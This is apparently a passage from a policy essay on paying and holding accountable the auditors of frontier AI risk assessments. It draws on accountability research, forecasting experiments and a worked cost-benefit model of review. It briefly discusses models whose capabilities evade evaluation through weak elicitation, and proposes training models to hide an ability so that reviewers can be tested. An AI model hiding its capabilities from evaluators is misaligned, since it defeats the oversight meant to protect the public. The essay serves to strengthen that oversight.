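Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for big companies. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a review would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. A company must spend $1 billion over three years to count as large under the FRONTIER Act, and $1 million is 0.1% of that. The cost would be a much heavier burden for a start-up if a later law extended the duty to small developers. Small auditing firms could also struggle to pay for the secure offices and paperwork that a licence might require, leaving the work to a few big consultancies.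 Anthropic has already worked with one, Accenture, to set up an evaluation practice.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the safety of their securities. A bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could try another, and agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI developers will shop for evaluators in the same way. The example is worrying, but the agencies also had poor models of the housing market, so the example does not show how much of their error came from being paid by the banks.

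A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence. The law there required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system at 473 factories, and published the results in 2013. Half of the factories, chosen at random, kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors remeasured pollution at some of the factories, and in the second year the assigned auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

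Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from finding more honest people.

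The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effects of the central fund, random assignment and repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk. An inspector can measure the same chimney a week later, but nobody can measure whether a model would have caused a catastrophe. Someone reviewing an AI assessment could still repeat a sample of its tests, which would catch false or careless measurements but not necessarily bad judgement about what they mean.

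Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for IVOs, in which developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund and a separate administrator would choose and pay the reviewer. American drug companies already pay similar fees towards the government's review of their products. The administrator would need protection from political pressure, since whoever controlled the fund could send strict reviewers to some companies and lenient ones to others. Choosing randomly among qualified IVOs would reduce that danger, though it might not help much if only a handful qualified.

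The FRONTIER Act already provides for licences, fixed reporting dates and repeat assessments, so Congress could add a fund to pay auditors and assign them at random without redesigning the rest. Judging by the evidence from Gujarat, these changes would probably encourage honest reporting more than the threat of losing a licence after a disaster, because auditors would have a reason to be accurate in every report.

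## When does review make an assessment more accurate, and how should past accuracy decide who reviews?

Review tends to make an assessment more accurate when the reviewer has evidence the assessor lacked, or when the assessor knew before she started that someone well informed would question her. Assessors with poor records of accuracy should usually get more review than those with good ones, but hardly anyone who assesses AI has a long enough record to judge.

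### What people do when they have to justify a judgement

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to explain or defend a judgement to somebody. In a typical experiment, volunteers read evidence and reach a conclusion, and a random half of them expect to justify it afterwards. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. Researchers most often found that accountable people took longer to decide. People who take longer are usually trying harder, but they can be looking for either the right answer or one that will be easy to defend.

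Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed earlier research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People become more self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they do not know. It also helps if this person is well informed, cares about accuracy, wants to hear how they reached the judgement and has a legitimate reason to ask. People then try to anticipate objections, and so look harder at evidence against their own view.

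People who know what their audience thinks find it easiest to agree. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they said. Philip Tetlock, one of the two reviewers, told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions but does not always improve them. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reports that accountable people gave better calibrated probabilities in some experiments, but in others clung to failing plans or let irrelevant details distract them.

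Two experiments with professionals also gave different results. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes one in which professional regulators judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability seemed to help them remember the facts and stop them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. Lerner and Tetlock would predict roughly this for people who know whom they have to please.

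An employee who writes a risk report for a chief executive eager to release a model is in a similar position to the advertising staff. So is an official who expects to testify before a committee whose chairman has already proposed a ban. Timing matters too, because reviewers often arrive after authors have settled on a conclusion, when they are most likely to be defensive. Authors can still change their text at that stage, as Anthropic did when it revised its sabotage report during METR's review.

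### Judging the method or the result

A reviewer can hold an assessor to account for her method or for whether she turned out to be right. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found that judging the method mostly worked better in laboratory studies. People who expected questions about their method searched more thoroughly and gave better calibrated probabilities. This may be because judging people on results makes them anxious and gives them no guidance on how to be accurate. One exception was a study in which accountability for results made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required an overall impression.

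Patil and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that these findings apply to real organisations. First, laboratory volunteers seldom knew which methods the experimenter considered good, so they had to think hard about what they could defend, whereas employees usually know the rules and can follow a bad procedure because nobody will blame them for it. Second, experimenters often invited people in the method group to an interview about their reasoning, while people in the results group sometimes only got a bonus for being right. The interview may have made volunteers feel respected, which could explain some of the difference.

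A much longer experiment had nearly the opposite result. From August 2014 to June 2015, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to be judged on their results, their method or both equally. The 1,850 participants answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All three groups had the same 90 minutes of training. Half of a forecaster's method score came from habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of her written reasoning.

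The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 2. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings of a comment that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
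| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

A forecaster who puts about 63% on the right answer to a yes-or-no question scores 0.28, and one who puts about 59% on it scores 0.33. The gap between the results and method groups was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it grew during the season. It was less clear for individual forecasters than for group averages, and on one measure of accuracy the individuals in the two groups did not differ significantly overall.

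Forecasters who were not accountable at all did much worse, scoring 0.41. But they had joined by a separate route with fewer entry requirements, so they may already have been weaker forecasters. They also had no training, but this probably mattered little, because among forecasters judged on results, those with and without training scored about the same.

The method group wrote the most persuasive comments despite making the least accurate forecasts. Readers who changed their minds became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the comment, so good explanations helped other forecasters. But a legislator who chose an adviser for how well the adviser explained forecasts could easily choose an inaccurate forecaster.

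This experiment is hard to apply to AI mainly because its forecasters got clear answers about three times a month, while someone who assesses the risk of a catastrophe may never get one. The researchers left open whether judging results works as well when there is less feedback, and a better set of rules might have helped the group judged on method. It seems reasonable to judge AI assessors on results where these come quickly, as with predictions of test scores, and mostly on method where they do not. The FRONTIER Act would hold verifiers accountable for results by threatening to revoke their licences after a failure, but results are very rare in this area.

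### Why blame alone does not help

Tetlock and Mellers point out that accountability can reduce the total number of errors only if it improves the assessor's information or the way she uses it. Otherwise it changes the mix of misses and false alarms. Some safe models will look dangerous in tests, and some dangerous ones will look safe. Fear of her boss won't help an assessor tell them apart, but it can lead her to call more of the doubtful models dangerous, which means fewer misses and more false alarms.

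Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for warning of Iraqi weapons that did not exist. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls this pattern "accountability ping-pong". Each round of blame gives analysts a reason to make the opposite mistake next time.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an assessor examines 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. She flags 14 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 safe ones.

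A reviewer with evidence of her own then checks the 78 models that the assessor cleared. She catches half of the misses, which is 3 models, and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, which is 3.6 on average. The review therefore removes 3 misses and adds 3.6 false alarms. Leaving aside the time and money the review takes, it reduces total harm if a miss does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a false alarm.

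More generally, let m be the number of dangerous models the assessor cleared and s the number of safe ones she cleared. Let h be the share of the dangerous ones that the reviewer catches, and f the share of the safe ones that she wrongly flags. Review pays when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (f × s) / (h × m)

| Situation | Misses caught | New false alarms | A miss must cost more than |
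|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer with her own evidence | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 false alarms |
| Reviewer who wrongly flags 25% of safe models | 3 | 18 | 6 false alarms |
| Careful reviewer, but the assessor missed only 1 model | 0.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 false alarms |
| Reviewer who rereads the same evidence and catches 5% of misses | 0.3 | 3.6 | 12 false alarms |

The assessor could also catch 3 more dangerous models without a reviewer, by lowering her own threshold. If the test scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, she would wrongly flag about 10 more safe models. The careful reviewer does much better than that because she brings new information. The reviewer who flags 25% of safe models does worse, so it would be better to lower the assessor's threshold than to use that reviewer.

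In this example, rereading the same evidence is no better than picking models at random, because the reviewer flags 5% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. A real reviewer would often do better. METR, for example, found places where Anthropic's report needed more analysis without rerunning every test. But if weak elicitation hid a capability, it will be missing from the results that both the assessor and the reviewer read, so their errors are linked. Reviewers who run new tests can also repeat the assessor's errors if they use the same faulty benchmark or had the same training.

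Review is therefore most useful when the assessor often misses dangerous models, the reviewer's errors are independent of the assessor's, and misses do great harm. But even the careful reviewer leaves 3 dangerous models undetected, so if a miss does more harm than about 23 false alarms, it is better to restrict all 78 models than to rely on her verdicts. Someone who thinks each miss could kill millions of people should probably spend less effort on reviewing verdicts and more on safeguards that apply to every model.

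Which verdicts to review also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the careful reviewer instead checks the 22 models that the assessor flagged. She correctly clears half of the 8 safe ones but wrongly clears 5% of the 14 dangerous ones, so she removes 4 false alarms and adds 0.7 misses. This helps only if a miss is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, reviewers should check only the models that the assessor cleared, although developers will usually ask them to check the flagged ones.

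Reviewers also charge fees and delay releases. If the fees and delays together did as much harm as 3 false alarms, the careful reviewer would be worth using only when a miss did more than 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm, instead of 1.2 times.

### How much can 20 cases reveal?

In the example, everyone knows how often the assessor makes mistakes, but in practice someone has to estimate it, and an estimate from a few cases is very uncertain. An assessor who missed 6 of 20 dangerous models has an observed miss rate of 30%, but the 95% interval for her true rate runs from about 12% to 54%. For a rival who missed only 1 of 20, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Even for an assessor who caught all 20, it extends up to 17%.

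The intervals overlap, so the rival's much better record may be due to chance. Two equally good assessors who missed 7 models between them would differ by this much about 9% of the time. An 80% chance of clearly distinguishing an assessor who misses 30% of dangerous models from one who misses 15% would require testing each on about 120 confirmed dangerous models, far more than anyone has.

This uncertainty can affect the decision to review less than it affects the ranking of assessors. Depending on where the rate falls between 12% and 54%, the careful reviewer becomes worth using when a miss is somewhere between 0.7 and 3 times as bad as a false alarm. A government that thinks a miss is at least 10 times as bad should hire her at any of these rates. It would need to be more careful about her own ability, because if it knew only that she had caught 3 of 6 misses, her true catch rate could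 be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

An assessor's past accuracy may also not predict their accuracy on new models. Tetlock and Mellers report that people who forecast politics well in one area were only slightly more likely to do so in another. They expect no forecaster or method to be best at everything, because rare events differ from common ones and unstable periods from stable ones. An assessor who was right about ten models that could not hide their abilities might be wrong about an eleventh that can. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's accuracy on short-term questions did little to predict how worried they were about the long term.

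So a government should use records cautiously. Before comparing assessors, it could pull each one's miss rate towards the average. Suppose assessors typically miss 20%, and the government gives that average as much weight as 20 cases. The assessor who missed 6 of 20 then has an estimated miss rate of 25%, and the rival who missed 1 has 12.5%. The first still deserves more review, but the gap between their rates has halved. The government would have to guess how much weight to give the average, at least until it had data from several assessors.

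The reviewing body should also check a random sample of work from assessors with excellent records. Otherwise, an assessor who had been lucky, or whose work had got worse, could keep her reputation for years.

### Is accuracy the only reason to review?

Even if legislators never caught an error, they would still have a claim to examine assessments, because their constituents bear the risk and someone has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An excellent forecasting record does not give anyone the authority to decide that for the public. Two people could agree on every number in the worked example and still disagree about hiring the reviewer who flags 25% of safe models, because one thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 10 times as bad.

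Legislators could set the threshold for restricting a model without changing the assessor's findings. If releasing a dangerous model is R times as bad as restricting a safe one, the policy that minimises expected harm is to restrict any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 1/(1 + R). With R at 6, the threshold is about 14%, and with R at 50 it is about 2%. An assessor who gives a model a 10% chance of being dangerous can report 10%, and the legislature's choice of R determines whether the developer may release it. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers likewise want measures of accuracy that separate judgements of probability from judgements of value.

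Actual laws would be more complicated than this formula, because some dangerous models are worse than others and a legislature might never agree on a number. But even a rough range would give assessors more guidance than an instruction to keep risk "low".

People also disagree about how independent assessors should be. Some think analysts should serve elected politicians as their customers, while others think they should be as independent as a central bank. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that independent central banks have managed the trade-off between inflation and unemployment better. They also worry that analysts who answer only to each other may end up writing only for each other, as some academics do, and that analysts who depend entirely on politicians may tell politicians what they want to hear.

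The comparison with central banks is helpful but imperfect, because inflation figures come out every month and the public can see when a central bank is doing badly. An AI assessor can make serious mistakes for years without anyone noticing, which makes complete independence harder to justify. This is a reason to let legislators demand explanations and records, but not to let them change a probability, because making warnings less accurate doesn't help the public.

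### Building a record that someone can score

To be scored, a prediction needs a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. For example, an assessor could give a 20% chance that, within six months of release, an outside tester with ten times the computing budget will get the model to complete an attack it failed in the developer's tests. The result would also show whether the assessor understood how much her testing had missed. A dozen such predictions for each new model would produce useful evidence long before anyone could score a forecast of catastrophe.

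Tetlock and Mellers list seven common objections to scoring analysts on accuracy, and several apply to AI. One is that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts, for example by leading a developer to restrict a model. Predictions about test results mostly avoid this problem, because testers can still examine a model that the public cannot use. Predictions that depend on a condition, such as release without safeguards, should count only if the condition is met.

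Another objection is that a forecast can be nearly right but miss its deadline. An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years but not within five was wrong about the date, yet much closer than most of his colleagues. Asking for probabilities at several dates would give him some credit. Assessors may also excuse a false alarm by saying that a miss would have been worse. That may be a reason to restrict the model, but not to overstate the probability, so the record should list the forecast and the decision separately.

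Assessors might also try to improve their scores dishonestly. When the food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce steady growth. An AI assessor could fill her record with easy predictions or reclassify an error as "almost right". An outsider should therefore write some of the questions and judge all of the answers. Assessors should also answer the same questions where possible. The Congressional Budget Office can compare its errors with private forecasters' errors because they all forecast the same economy, but AI assessors mostly make different claims about different models.

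Reviewers also need a track record, and they could build one faster. A government could give candidates a set of old assessments, some with planted errors, and count how many errors they caught and how many sound passages they wrongly criticised. For hands-on reviewers, it could train some models to hide a harmless but detectable ability and see who found it. The government could then estimate h and f from dozens of cases instead of six. The main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

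Researchers with security clearances could score classified forecasts on a fixed date, but outsiders would also want proof that the agency had not rewritten them. The agency could publish a cryptographic hash of each forecast, a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing any word in the forecast would change the string. If the agency added random characters to the text first, outsiders could not discover the forecast by guessing its contents. The agency would also have to number its forecasts and publish a hash for every one, because otherwise it could later reveal only the successes.

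Assessors should also publish their corrections, with the date, the size of the change and who found the mistake. METR and Epoch AI already publish much of this. A corrected judgement should keep its original score, or assessors could erase their errors by correcting them. But if a government cut an assessor's funding every time she reported her own mistake, assessors would soon report fewer mistakes. The government would do better to penalise concealed errors much more heavily than disclosed ones.

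Scoring can look like an accusation because, as Tetlock and Mellers note, people tend to demand measurable results from organisations they distrust. Critics of big companies want hiring figures, for example, and critics of public schools want test scores. AI developers might resist scoring less if government testers and outside reviewers were scored under the same rules. It would also help if both political parties agreed on the rules before anyone knew whose forecasts would score badly.
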